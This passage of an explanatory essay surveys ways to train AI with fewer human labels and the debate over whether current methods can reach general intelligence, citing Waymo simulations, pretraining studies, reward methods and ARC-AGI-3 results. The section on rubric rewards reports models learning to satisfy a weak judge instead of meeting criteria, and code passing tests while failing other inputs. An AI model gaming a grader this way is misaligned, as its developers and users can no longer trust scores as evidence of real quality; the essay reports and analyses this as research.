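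The long tail is harder to deal with than a list of rare objects suggests, because a training set can contain thousands of school buses and thousands of cars in the way of a bus and still lack the particular combination that leads the software to make a mistake. Driving more miles uncovers such combinations, but discovering them on public roads can be dangerous.

### Simulating scenes the fleet never met

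Engineers can use a simulator to look for these failures without putting anyone at risk. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Reconstructions can only test situations that have already happened.

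In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a system that can generate new driving situations. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images, so that the driving software receives both. Its examples include a tornado, an elephant in the road and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, which the fleet is unlikely to have recorded often, if at all.

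Engineers can control the simulation in three ways:

- They can describe a scene in words, or change its weather or time of day.
- They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users.
- They can make the car drive differently from how it drove in a recording, and see what would have followed.

The last of these deals with a problem from behaviour cloning, where a recording shows only what happened after the driver's actual choices. Older simulators rebuilt a scene from recorded images, and the picture broke down when the simulated car strayed too far from the original route. Waymo says the World Model works better in these cases because it can generate the parts of the scene that no camera recorded.

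Somebody still has to think of the scene, or at least the kind of variation to try. The system can turn ordinary dashcam videos into simulations, including those filmed by other drivers, but a person has to choose the video. A search through random variations would need some way to recognise a failure. In the school bus case, an engineer would have had to simulate a car waiting for a bus long enough for the software to treat the waiting car as an obstacle.

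The simulation also has to be realistic. To test how the software responds to a flood, the simulated water must look realistic in camera images and reflect laser light as real water does, and a car that enters it must lose its grip at a realistic depth. Other drivers must also react plausibly, because if they always make room for the taxi, the software may appear safer than it is. Realism is hardest to check in the scenes for which the system is most useful, because Waymo has no recordings of its own to compare them with. In its announcement, Waymo shows many generated videos but doesn't report how closely they match real sensor data. It acknowledges that long simulations are harder to keep stable, although a more efficient version of the model can run longer ones.

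Even a realistic simulated scene doesn't specify how a car should respond. One of the videos in the February announcement shows a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in the water. About ten weeks later, a Waymo car detected flood water on a real road and drove on. The two roads were different, and the company hasn't said whether it had used such scenes to test how its cars respond on faster roads. To learn anything from a simulated flood, engineers must also decide when a car should stop, when it may continue slowly, and how to score a car that gets through by luck.

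## Training methods that need fewer human labels

Human judgments, such as when a car should stop for flood water, are slow to collect one case at a time. Developers can reduce hand labelling by taking the answers from the data itself, using a model or a written rule to supply them, or having a program check the model's output. People still choose the data, name the classes and write the tests.

### Pretraining on unlabelled data

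Satellite radar works at night and through cloud, and the European Sentinel-1 archive is large and free. Radar pictures are hard for non-experts to read, so labels for them are scarce. Natsume, Yun and Yeo (2026), in *Data-Efficient ConvNeXt Pretraining for High-Resolution Sentinel-1 GRD SAR Representation Learning*, got round this with self-supervised pretraining and fine-tuning:

1. A program covers random patches of each unlabelled radar picture.
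2. One network, the encoder, turns the visible patches into a set of numbers. A second network, the decoder, uses those numbers to redraw the covered patches.
3. Gradient descent adjusts both networks to make the redrawn patches closer to the real ones.
4. The researchers discard the decoder, attach a new output layer to the encoder and train the result on labelled pictures.

To redraw a covered patch well, the encoder has to learn patterns, such as how a river continues or how a field differs from a forest. The model then needs labelled pictures only to connect those patterns to class names.

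Pretraining used pictures from 243,968 places and took less than nine hours on four graphics processors. Natsume and colleagues compared the result with the same network started from random values. On EuroSAT, a test of land-use classification, the accuracies were:

| Share of labels used | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.9% | 59.5% |
| 10% | 73.5% | 82.3% |
| 25% | 78.6% | 85.0% |
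| 100% | 83.3% | 88.5% |

The pretrained network did better with a quarter of the labels than the network without pretraining did with all of them. Across four tasks, pretraining cut the number of labels needed to match training with all the labels by roughly half to three-quarters. Some pretraining pictures came from places close to those in the tests, but removing them changed the results by less than 0.1 points. The benefit was smallest for flood mapping, which involves comparing pictures taken before and after a flood. Pretraining had used single pictures, so it gave the network no practice at comparing two.

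The reduction in labels can be much larger on easier tasks. *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* (2026) reports that a pretrained network reached its maximum accuracy of 90.1% on CIFAR-10 with about 2,000 of the 50,000 labels.

Some comparisons exaggerate how many labels pretraining saves. *EchoJEPA* (Munim, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2026) describes a network pretrained on 18 million ultrasound videos of the heart. Using 1% of the labels, it identified the camera view correctly 79% of the time, while the best rival reached 42% using all of them. But the rivals were pretrained too, so the result mainly compares ways of pretraining. A more controlled test suggests why these methods differ so much. Two identical networks learned from the same 525,000 videos. One predicted the hidden pixels and reached 40.4%, while the other predicted an encoder's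 numerical summary of the hidden part and reached 85.5%. Ultrasound images are full of random speckle, which a network must reproduce if it is trained to predict every pixel. People therefore still decide what to hide and what the network should predict, and these decisions greatly affect its accuracy.

The choice of pretraining data matters most when labels are scarce. *Domain-Specific Self-Supervised Learning for Cuneiform Sign Representation* (2026) studies the script of ancient Mesopotamia, which few people can read. With 1% of the labels, about a thousand, a network pretrained on cuneiform reached 43.5%, compared with 23.1% for one pretrained on ImageNet. With all the labels, they reached 85.5% and 83.9%. When labels are plentiful, pretraining can even slightly lower performance. *Phenomenon-Graph JEPA* (2026) is a ten-person study of contactless heart and breathing sensors. In one setting,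 pretraining raised the score from 27.4 to 39.9 with about 1% of the labels but lowered it from 78.6 to 76.5 with all of them.

Even unlabelled data can be hard to find for the rarest cases. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no such system had covered before. The system learned first from recordings without transcripts. Speakers of another language can add it by supplying a few transcribed recordings, although the results are less accurate than with full training. But many languages have little or no presence online, so Meta worked with local organisations that recruited and paid native speakers. The project's published dataset covers over 300 languages, with an average of ten hours of transcribed speech for each.

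### A model's own guesses as labels

A developer with a few labelled examples and a large unlabelled pool can also let the model label the pool. The developer trains a model on the labelled examples, runs it on the pool, keeps the predictions above a confidence threshold as "pseudo-labels", and trains again on the labelled and pseudo-labelled examples together. People still supply the first labels and the list of classes.

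Random mistakes in the pseudo-labels would mostly raise the number of examples needed. But a model's mistakes usually follow a pattern, and retraining strengthens it. Suppose a model is trained on 95 dogs and 5 foxes, then used to label a pool of 950 dogs and 50 foxes. Because it has seen few foxes, it confidently labels 30 of the 50 "dog" and gets everything else right. The enlarged training set now contains 55 foxes, 25 labelled "fox" and 30 labelled "dog". A second model that learns the most common label for foxes will label every fox "dog". Even 50 mistakes among the 1,045 dogs would not have the same effect, because "dog" would still be by far their most common label.

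Long-tailed data makes this worse because the rare classes start with the fewest correct labels to outweigh the mistakes. Raising the confidence threshold doesn't reliably help. *Keep It on a Leash* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that confident pseudo-labels could still contain many errors, especially when the mix of classes in the unlabelled pool differed from that in the labelled set. In one of its tests, the most common class had 400 labelled pictures and the rarest had eight.

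In their remedy, the program accepts a pseudo-label only if the model gives the same confident answer for a lightly altered and a heavily altered copy of the picture. It also takes a vote over several training steps, then counts the accepted labels in each class and corrects the loss for their frequencies. This raised accuracy by up to 16 percentage points over earlier methods. The method still assumes that every picture in the pool belongs to a class on the list. If the list contains only dogs and foxes, a picture of a badger is either mislabelled or goes unused.

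### Written rules as labels

In weak supervision, people write rules that label many examples at once. Makrehchi (2025), in *Reverse Supervision at Scale*, lists rules of thumb, small programs and existing databases among the sources of such labels. For spam, one rule might check for the word "prize", another for a suspicious link and a third for an unfamiliar sender. Each rule is often wrong, so a program combines their results into one label for each message.

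The program can estimate how accurate the rules are without any correct labels. If three rules are each right 80% of the time and err independently, any two of them agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of messages. The program can work backwards from the three agreement rates to the 80%, if the rules are right more often than wrong. The majority vote is then right about 90% of the time.

The calculation fails if the rules make the same mistakes. A new kind of fraud might mention no prize, contain no link and use a stolen address book, so all three rules would pass it. The program would count their agreement as a sign of accuracy. Somebody would have to notice the fraud before a fourth rule could be written to catch it. Rules for common cases take little effort to write, but a rare case needs its own rule just as it needs its own labelled examples.

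### Data and answers from a stronger model

A developer can ask a capable model for the answers, or for both the questions and the answers, instead of writing rules. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, had a language model with 32 billion parameters write full solutions to mathematics problems. They kept the solutions whose final answers were correct and trained a model with 14 billion parameters to reproduce them. The smaller model's score on problems from a 2024 American mathematics contest rose from 13% to 52%. Nobody had to write a worked solution by hand, although filtering the solutions required a correct final answer for each problem.

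A dataset made this way has few examples of the problems that the generator struggles to solve. If the larger model solves a problem in half of its attempts, sixteen attempts will almost certainly yield a usable solution. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, sixteen will yield one only 15% of the time. The problems that the smaller model most needs help with are therefore the most likely to be missing from the dataset. For an essay or a medical opinion there may be no filter, in which case the generator's mistakes become labels.

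A generator may also be strong in a field other than the one where it is needed. Natsume and colleagues tried to improve their radar network by having it imitate a model trained on optical images. The training loss fell, but results on the radar tasks didn't improve. Artificial scenes, such as Waymo's simulated floods, have the same weakness.

Makrehchi calls generative models "label amplifiers". In his view they can multiply a small set of human labels, but people must specify the task and check the results against examples they have verified.

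### Letting a program check the answer

A model can also learn from its own attempts if a program can check which ones succeeded, a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that in 2025 it became the "de facto new major stage" in training language models (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Suppose the task is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The correct answer is 47. One round of training goes as follows:

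1. The model writes eight solutions, which differ because it picks each word partly at random.
2. A program compares the final answer of each solution with 47. Two are right and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward, 0.25, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43. The right solutions score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58.
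4. Gradient descent makes the words of the right solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how much one update can change.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure, called GRPO. For a coding task, the program in step 2 runs the model's code on a set of tests.

People supply the problem and the answer or tests, but not the solution. One stored answer can be used to grade any number of attempts. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 5,000 problems and collected about 61,000 attempts in each run, or roughly twelve per stored answer.

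If all eight solutions are wrong, every score in step 3 is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will get all eight wrong more than 99% of the time. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, usually because of its pretraining. The check can also miss faults. A solution with two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one, and so does code that passes the tests but fails on other inputs.

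### Rubrics for work that no program can check

A program can't check a doctor's advice by comparing it with a stored number. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each question a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria and used another language model to judge the answers. In one version, the reward is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Suppose a rubric about a child's fever has an essential criterion with weight 1.0, an important one with weight 0.7 and an optional one with weight 0.3. An answer that misses only the important one gets 1.3/2.0, or 0.65. A verifiable reward is the special case in which the rubric has only one criterion and a program can check it.

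*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines the two kinds of check, using a program to test the criteria that have a definite target and a language model to judge the rest.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when the judge read the rubric and gave one overall grade. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 medical questions and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations.

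| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's grade, without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's grade, using a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubric by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |

A model could write rubrics about as useful as those written by people, but only when it had a good answer to work from. Much of what the experts contributed may be that answer.

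Rubrics can also be cheap to reuse. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a run with 402 prompts and an average of about seven expert-curated criteria per prompt. The judge cost about $12. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then fell in the next two.

A rising score may only mean that the model has learned what the judge accepts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and compared its decisions with those of three stronger models. Of the criteria that the weak judge had newly begun to mark as met on medical questions, the stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% at first and 65% by the end. With a better judge in training, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical mistakes included accepting an answer that gave only one of two required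 facts or mentioned the right topic without making the required point.

This weakens the HealthBench comparison above, since GPT-4o-mini also supplied the rewards there and graded the main tests. The models trained with rubrics may have scored higher partly because they learned to satisfy that judge. The gap between rubrics written with and without reference answers is harder to explain this way, because the same kind of judge applied both.

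A better judge can't make up for a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers without it. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A rubric writer has to foresee how answers can go wrong, because training reinforces any fault the rubric omits if that fault helps meet the other criteria.

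### Whether the skills carry over to other tasks

If training on checkable tasks improved only those tasks, every new skill would need its own checker. To test whether the gains carry over to other tasks, Huan and colleagues trained the same model on mathematics in two ways. One version learned to imitate a larger model's solutions, while the other was rewarded only for correct final answers. Each figure below is the average of four tests.

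| Type of test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as coding and science | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks, such as following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both improved reasoning outside mathematics on average, but imitation damaged the model's other skills. Reinforcement learning changed the model's word probabilities much less, which may be why it preserved more of what the model could already do. It trains the model on its own solutions, whereas imitation trains it to write like another model.

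Some apparent gains come from learning how to present an answer. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to produce counterexamples that a program could check, then tested them on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems absent from the training data. The score was 13% before training, 55% after imitation and 65% after reinforcement learning. The original model scored so low largely because it didn't put its answers in the expected format, which it learned to do during imitation. The ten-point gain from reinforcement learning is therefore better evidence that the training transferred to other problems.

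Formatting explains little of the improvement in Yin and colleagues' experiments. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone raised its score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 58.5% to 82.9%. On MATH-500, reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%, while formatting errors were already under 2% before training. But on a set of difficult science questions, the mathematics-trained model scored 43.4%, the same as before.

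The model also improved at open-ended conversation, but much less than it could have. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares its answers with another model's, rose from 4.3% to 29.9%. Training on conversations with a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer, raised it to 61.2%. A similar model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions reached only 30.3%, so adding more questions of that kind doesn't make up the difference. The reward model depends on a large collection of human preferences, so this method still needs some of the labelling that verifiable rewards avoid.

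The conversation-trained model also scored 79.2% on MATH-500, almost the same as the 79.8% from training on mathematics, although it never received a correct answer to a mathematics problem during this training. Perhaps the reward model recognises good reasoning, as Yin and colleagues suggest. Or a short period of training may mostly bring out abilities acquired in pretraining. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work that fits this second explanation, in which even spurious rewards produced substantial gains. Better scores after training on one task therefore don't prove that the model learned a new general skill from it.

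Researchers also disagree about which subjects transfer best. Yang and colleagues trained models separately on six subjects and found mathematics among the least transferable. Training on tables raised accuracy on simulation tasks by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised it by 5.0. A random mixture of all six did better on every subject than training on any one alone. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found mathematics the strongest source and database queries the most isolated subject. It compared the minimum accuracy that a mathematical bound guarantees, while Yang and colleagues compared measured accuracy, so the two rankings needn't match. For now, a developer who needs a particular skill has good reason to include tasks that exercise it in training.

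### How much human supervision is left

Labels are arguably no longer the main bottleneck for many tasks. A pretrained network can reach its best accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one in 25 of the labels, a program can grade thousands of attempts against one stored answer, and a chatbot can sort film reviews when given a one-sentence instruction. Developers still pay people to write tasks and rubrics, but mostly for harder work.

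Lao (2026), in *Position*, accepts that pretraining works but objects to treating unlabelled pictures as free of human supervision. Photographers put a tiger in the middle of the frame, and web searches for "cup" mostly return cups with their handles on the right. People also choose what a network should ignore. Many methods train it to treat a picture and its mirror image as the same, which works for cats, but mirroring a road sign can reverse its meaning. Lao shows that one family of models improved as developers added pictures centred on a single object but got worse when they added more general scenes.

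Lao discusses the objection that all learning involves human choices, so calling them supervision is uninformative. He replies that if the choices are unavoidable, researchers should state them, because otherwise nobody can tell where a method will work. Some useful regularities, such as the way objects move, also depend little on human choice.

Lao's argument has more to do with the problem of unforeseen situations than with the dependence on labelled data. The photographer who centres a tiger does so for other reasons and costs the developer nothing, so this kind of supervision doesn't bring back the expense of annotation. But the model learns from the scenes people like to photograph, so it may do worse with a tiger half hidden at the edge of a security camera's view.

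Makrehchi argues more directly that labels can't be eliminated. He imagines a developer with a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one, who tries every possible labelling of the large set, trains a model on each and keeps the one that does best on the small set. With two classes and n unlabelled examples, there are 2ⁿ labellings. A computer that tested a billion labellings a second would need about 40 trillion years for 100 photographs. An ideal quantum computer working at the same rate could finish in about 13 days, but would need 40 trillion years for 200 photographs.

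The calculation is correct, but it rules out only blind search, which nobody needs to use. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest had far more possible settings than that, and gradient descent found a good one in less than a week without trying them all. Pretraining and pseudo-labels also use the structure of the data to avoid blind search, and Makrehchi agrees that structure reduces the amount of searching needed.

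Makrehchi's other argument, that somebody has to specify the task, is stronger. The same pool of animal photographs could be used to sort animals by species, by age or by whether they need a vet, and the photographs don't determine which of these the user wants. Makrehchi thinks specifying the task requires a first set of representative labels, but a written instruction may be enough for a task that a chatbot can already do.

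Testing still needs labels even when training needs hardly any. To show with 95% confidence that a program's error rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs to test it on about 3,000 labelled cases and find no mistakes, by the same arithmetic as for driverless miles. That is about three times as many labels as the smallest cuneiform training set contained. The result would only be an average over all kinds of cases, so showing the same for hairless cats would take another 3,000 labelled pictures of hairless cats.

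## Does this rule out general intelligence from current methods?

No developer will ever collect 3,000 labelled pictures of every rare kind of cat, let alone of every rare thing in the world. Some researchers conclude from limits like this that current methods can't lead to general intelligence. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A generally intelligent system must handle situations that nobody foresaw.
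2. Current methods produce systems that do well only near their training data.
3. No finite effort can collect data near every situation in the world.
4. So current methods will not produce general intelligence.

Premise 1 is reasonable if it requires only what people can manage, since people also misjudge flood water and freeze in emergencies. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, denies that human intelligence is general at all. Talking to Google's James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he says that evolution specialised people for survival, which is why a $30 gadget can beat them at chess.

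The arithmetic of the long tail supports premise 3, but the amount of data needed depends on how the learner generalises. Suppose a road scene combines one of 1,000 objects with one of 1,000 places. A learner that treats each combination as a new case needs examples of all one million, which is more than anyone can photograph. A learner that learns objects and places separately might manage with a few thousand examples.

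Most of the argument therefore depends on premise 2, where the word "near" is vague. Whenever a model succeeds on something strange, a critic can say that the training data must have contained something similar. If no result could count against the premise, we would learn nothing from it. A fair test has to use tasks that the developers haven't seen, and someone has to state beforehand what makes those tasks unfamiliar.

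"Current methods" here means training deep networks by gradient descent, first to predict text and then on a mixture of human answers, rubrics and programs that check results. If the phrase meant only supervised learning from human labels, the conclusion would have little bearing on the systems that developers now build.

### Marcus and Chollet

In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), the psychologist Gary Marcus gave a very small example of premise 2. A network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers, but its training examples are all even, so they all end in 0. Given 1111, it produces 1110. Most people would copy the number correctly.

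Both rules, "copy every digit" and "copy three digits and write 0", fit the training examples perfectly, so the examples don't favour the first. Gradient descent changes each connection from an input in proportion to that input's value, and the last digit was always 0, so training never changed the connections needed to copy it.

Marcus later criticised large models more broadly. When Stanford researchers announced a "sweeping paradigm shift", Marcus and Davis (2021) replied in *Has AI found a new Foundation?* that only the name was new, since developers were still training a big network on an enormous amount of data and then adapting it. If that approach has a basic fault, a larger version may have it too.

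In *The limitations of deep learning* (2017), François Chollet described each layer of a neural network as a smooth formula that turns one list of numbers into another, which makes the whole network one long smooth mapping. Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued that learning this mapping requires examples packed densely over the range of possible inputs. He called this "local generalization" and contrasted it with people's "extreme generalization", the ability to adapt to something new with little or no data. In his example, a network would need thousands or millions of launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, but engineers can work out the physics and succeed in a few.

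Chollet also made a testable prediction. He wrote that even with millions of descriptions of software products, each paired with the code engineers had written for it, nobody could train a deep learning model to read a description and produce the codebase. He said that anything requiring reasoning or long-term planning was beyond deep learning models, "no matter how much data you throw at them".

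### What happened to Chollet's prediction

The prediction was wrong. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*We are near the end of the exponential*) that AI was writing 90% of the lines of code at his company. He called this a very weak test, since a person may still decide what the code should do.

A study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, is closer to what Chollet described. They gave AI agents a research question, a computer and six days, and the agents did all the engineering without human help. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) tests AI agents on developing a mobile app and getting it published, a task chosen partly because app stores may soon have to deal with spam from AI agents.

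The models that write code today count against Chollet's claim, because they are deep networks and his claim covered deep learning in general. This is true even though developers didn't train them the way he described, on pairs of descriptions and codebases. Developers trained them on all kinds of text and code, rewarded programs that passed tests, and let the models run their code and correct the mistakes.

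Chollet overlooked what happens when a network's output becomes part of its next input. A single pass through the layers allows only a limited number of steps and may be as limited as he thought, but a long chain of passes can do much more. A language model makes a new pass for each word, with its earlier words as input, so it makes 10,000 passes to write a 10,000-word solution. Chollet had imagined a network learning a smooth mapping to sort, but a language model can also write a sorting program and run it.

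### LeCun's 17-year-old driver

LeCun's version of the argument combines the two limits of supervised learning. He told Manyika that developers pay experts to write model answers, that this becomes "ridiculously expensive" as the range of questions grows, and that there is always a long tail of questions the system wasn't trained on. When a user asks one of these, a system that had seemed very clever can fail on something basic.

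That describes only one stage of training, and LeCun acknowledges that a computer can check programs and proofs. His point about expense is strongest for questions whose answers a computer can't check.

LeCun's best-known example is about driving. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while driverless systems need millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of simulated trials, and still drive less reliably than people. Waymo's crash record has since contradicted the claim about reliability, at least on the city streets where it operates. In February 2026, according to Gairola (2026) in *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful*, LeCun said only that no car can teach itself to drive in 20 hours as a 17-year-old can, which is still true.

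However, the teenager had already learned a lot before those 20 hours of lessons. By age 17, someone awake for 16 hours a day has had about 100,000 hours of experience of how things look and move, so the lessons are more like fine-tuning than training from scratch. LeCun would probably agree that this experience matters, since his company, AMI Labs, wants to build AI that understands the physical world as a child does, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

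A machine also doesn't have to learn as people do, because a software update gives every car what the developers have learned from the whole fleet. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles come to about 11 million hours at 25 miles an hour. A fleet of 540,000 cars would cover that distance in 20 hours of driving each. Waymo has fewer than 5,000 cars, and much of that driving may have taught the software nothing. But even a very slow learner can be practical if a company has to train it only once. None of this helps the first car that meets a situation new to the whole fleet, which is the case premise 1 is about.

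### World models

LeCun's own remedy is a world model, a program that takes the current state of the world and a possible action and predicts what the state will be afterwards:

next state = f(current state, action)

To plan, the system runs sequences of actions through the model, feeding each predicted state back in, and chooses a sequence that ends close to the goal. A car trained by behaviour cloning needs examples of what to do at a flooded road, but one with a good world model could predict that it would lose its grip in the water, and so stop without having seen a driver do so.

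Nobody can predict every ripple in the water, so LeCun wants the model to predict an abstract summary that leaves such details out. The heart ultrasound experiment described earlier supports this approach, because the network that predicted summaries did about twice as well as the one that predicted pixels.

A world model would make premise 2 less of an obstacle without removing it, because the model also has to learn from data. If that data includes few floods, the model may predict that the car will get through, and the plan will be wrong for the same reason a cloned policy would have been.

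In a lecture in April 2026, LeCun called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced that they were on a good path. He has a stake in this, since his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models. He has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, but he thinks this will take a different method.

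### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever helped build the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest and later co-founded OpenAI. In November 2025 he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). Coding models do very well on difficult tests, but he had seen one introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

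Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agree that the second will probably have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first. He suspects that developers make this worse by designing training tasks to resemble the tests they want models to do well on.

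A common reply is that people bring to a new task what they inherited through evolution as well as what they learned in childhood. Sutskever accepts this for seeing, hearing and moving. He remembers that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his childhood at home, and he thinks evolution may explain this. Our ancestors did no algebra and wrote no code, so he argues that if people still learn these subjects quickly and reliably, evolution must have given them a better way of learning, not just useful knowledge about the world.

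Amodei agrees that it is puzzling that models need so many more words than people do. A person who hears or reads 15,000 words a day takes in about 110 million in 20 years. A model pretrained on a trillion words gets about 9,000 times as many, and developers use several trillion. But he guesses that the difference doesn't matter. A model starts from random numbers, while a newborn's brain already has a lot of structure, so he places pretraining somewhere between a person's learning and the evolution of the species. Once trained, a model can learn quickly from material a user gives it.

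The two positions are more similar than they seem. If evolution produced a good learner by a slow and wasteful process, pretraining might too. Sutskever's examples suggest that pretraining hadn't produced one by the end of 2025, but they don't show that it can't.

### Paying for skills one at a time

Developers pay other companies to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or create a financial model in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025), Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that general intelligence isn't close if they won't.

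Patel gives the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the researcher had missed the point, because her laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and she will have a different small task tomorrow. An employer values her partly because nobody has to build a training programme for each task.

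A third possibility, which Patel partly concedes, is that teaching a skill once can be cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. If training a model to use spreadsheets costs $1 million and 10,000 companies use the result, each company's share is $100. The cost of teaching a model one company's refund policy or way of preparing slides can't be shared like this. Developers also compete for customers now, so heavy spending on expert data isn't good evidence of what they expect in five years.

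Amodei offers a different explanation. He expects training on a wide enough range of practice tasks to give models abilities they weren't trained for, as pretraining on a wide range of text did. He says the aim isn't to cover every skill, just as pretraining never aimed to cover every possible text. OpenAI's first GPT model learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had trained it for. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices, and the model continued the list by working out a rough relationship between the two.

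The transfer experiments described earlier are consistent with part of this. Training on mathematics also improved coding, but it helped open-ended conversation much less than training on conversations did. A broad mixture of tasks seems to help, though nobody has shown how broad it would have to be.

Patel's conclusion is about when general intelligence will arrive. He expects it within a decade or two, with human-level on-the-job learning perhaps 5 to 10 years away. Amodei gives a 90% chance of what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He sells these models, so he has an interest in giving a high number, but he also says he is least sure about tasks whose results are hard to check.

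### Games without instructions

Chollet designed a series of tests, ARC-AGI, to measure how well a system copes with puzzles it hasn't practised. The third, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of small turn-based games. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to try actions to see what they do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the leading models scored under 1% at launch.

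| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November score of 100% comes from TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), which also reports users' complaints about faults in the model. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the 70.3% in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

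The two set-ups differ in how much information a model retains. The standard one keeps only the notes the model writes. The adapted one also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long sessions. Constantin (2026) draws a strong conclusion from the gap, under the headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, where "harness" means the set-up.

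Memory clearly affects performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the standard set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, solved all six levels on an adapted set-up that let it keep its reasoning. But the adapted set-up doesn't supply the rules of any game, and people also keep their memories while they play. Nor can the adaptation explain the rise from under 1% to 62.7% on the standard set-up.

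GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. This result is relevant to Sutskever's complaint because the number of actions measures how quickly a player learns a new game, not only whether it wins. ARC Prize also found that the model wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and used them to plan. Those rules are a world model in LeCun's sense, though each set covers only a single game. Five months earlier, LeCun had said in his Brown lecture that almost no AI agents could predict the outcome of their actions.

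These results are the best evidence against premise 2 as a general claim, since the games were built to be unfamiliar, but they don't refute every version of it. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much practice its models had on similar games after March. Sutskever's suspicion about training for the tests would apply here. But OpenAI's models aren't the only systems with this ability. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning program in ARC Prize's own competition, which is open source and runs offline, scored 72.56%. Still, these games are much easier to explore safely than a freeway, because they show everything on a small grid and wait for the next move.

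### Paid projects and open problems in mathematics

The Remote Labor Index tests models on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often people judge the AI's result to be at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

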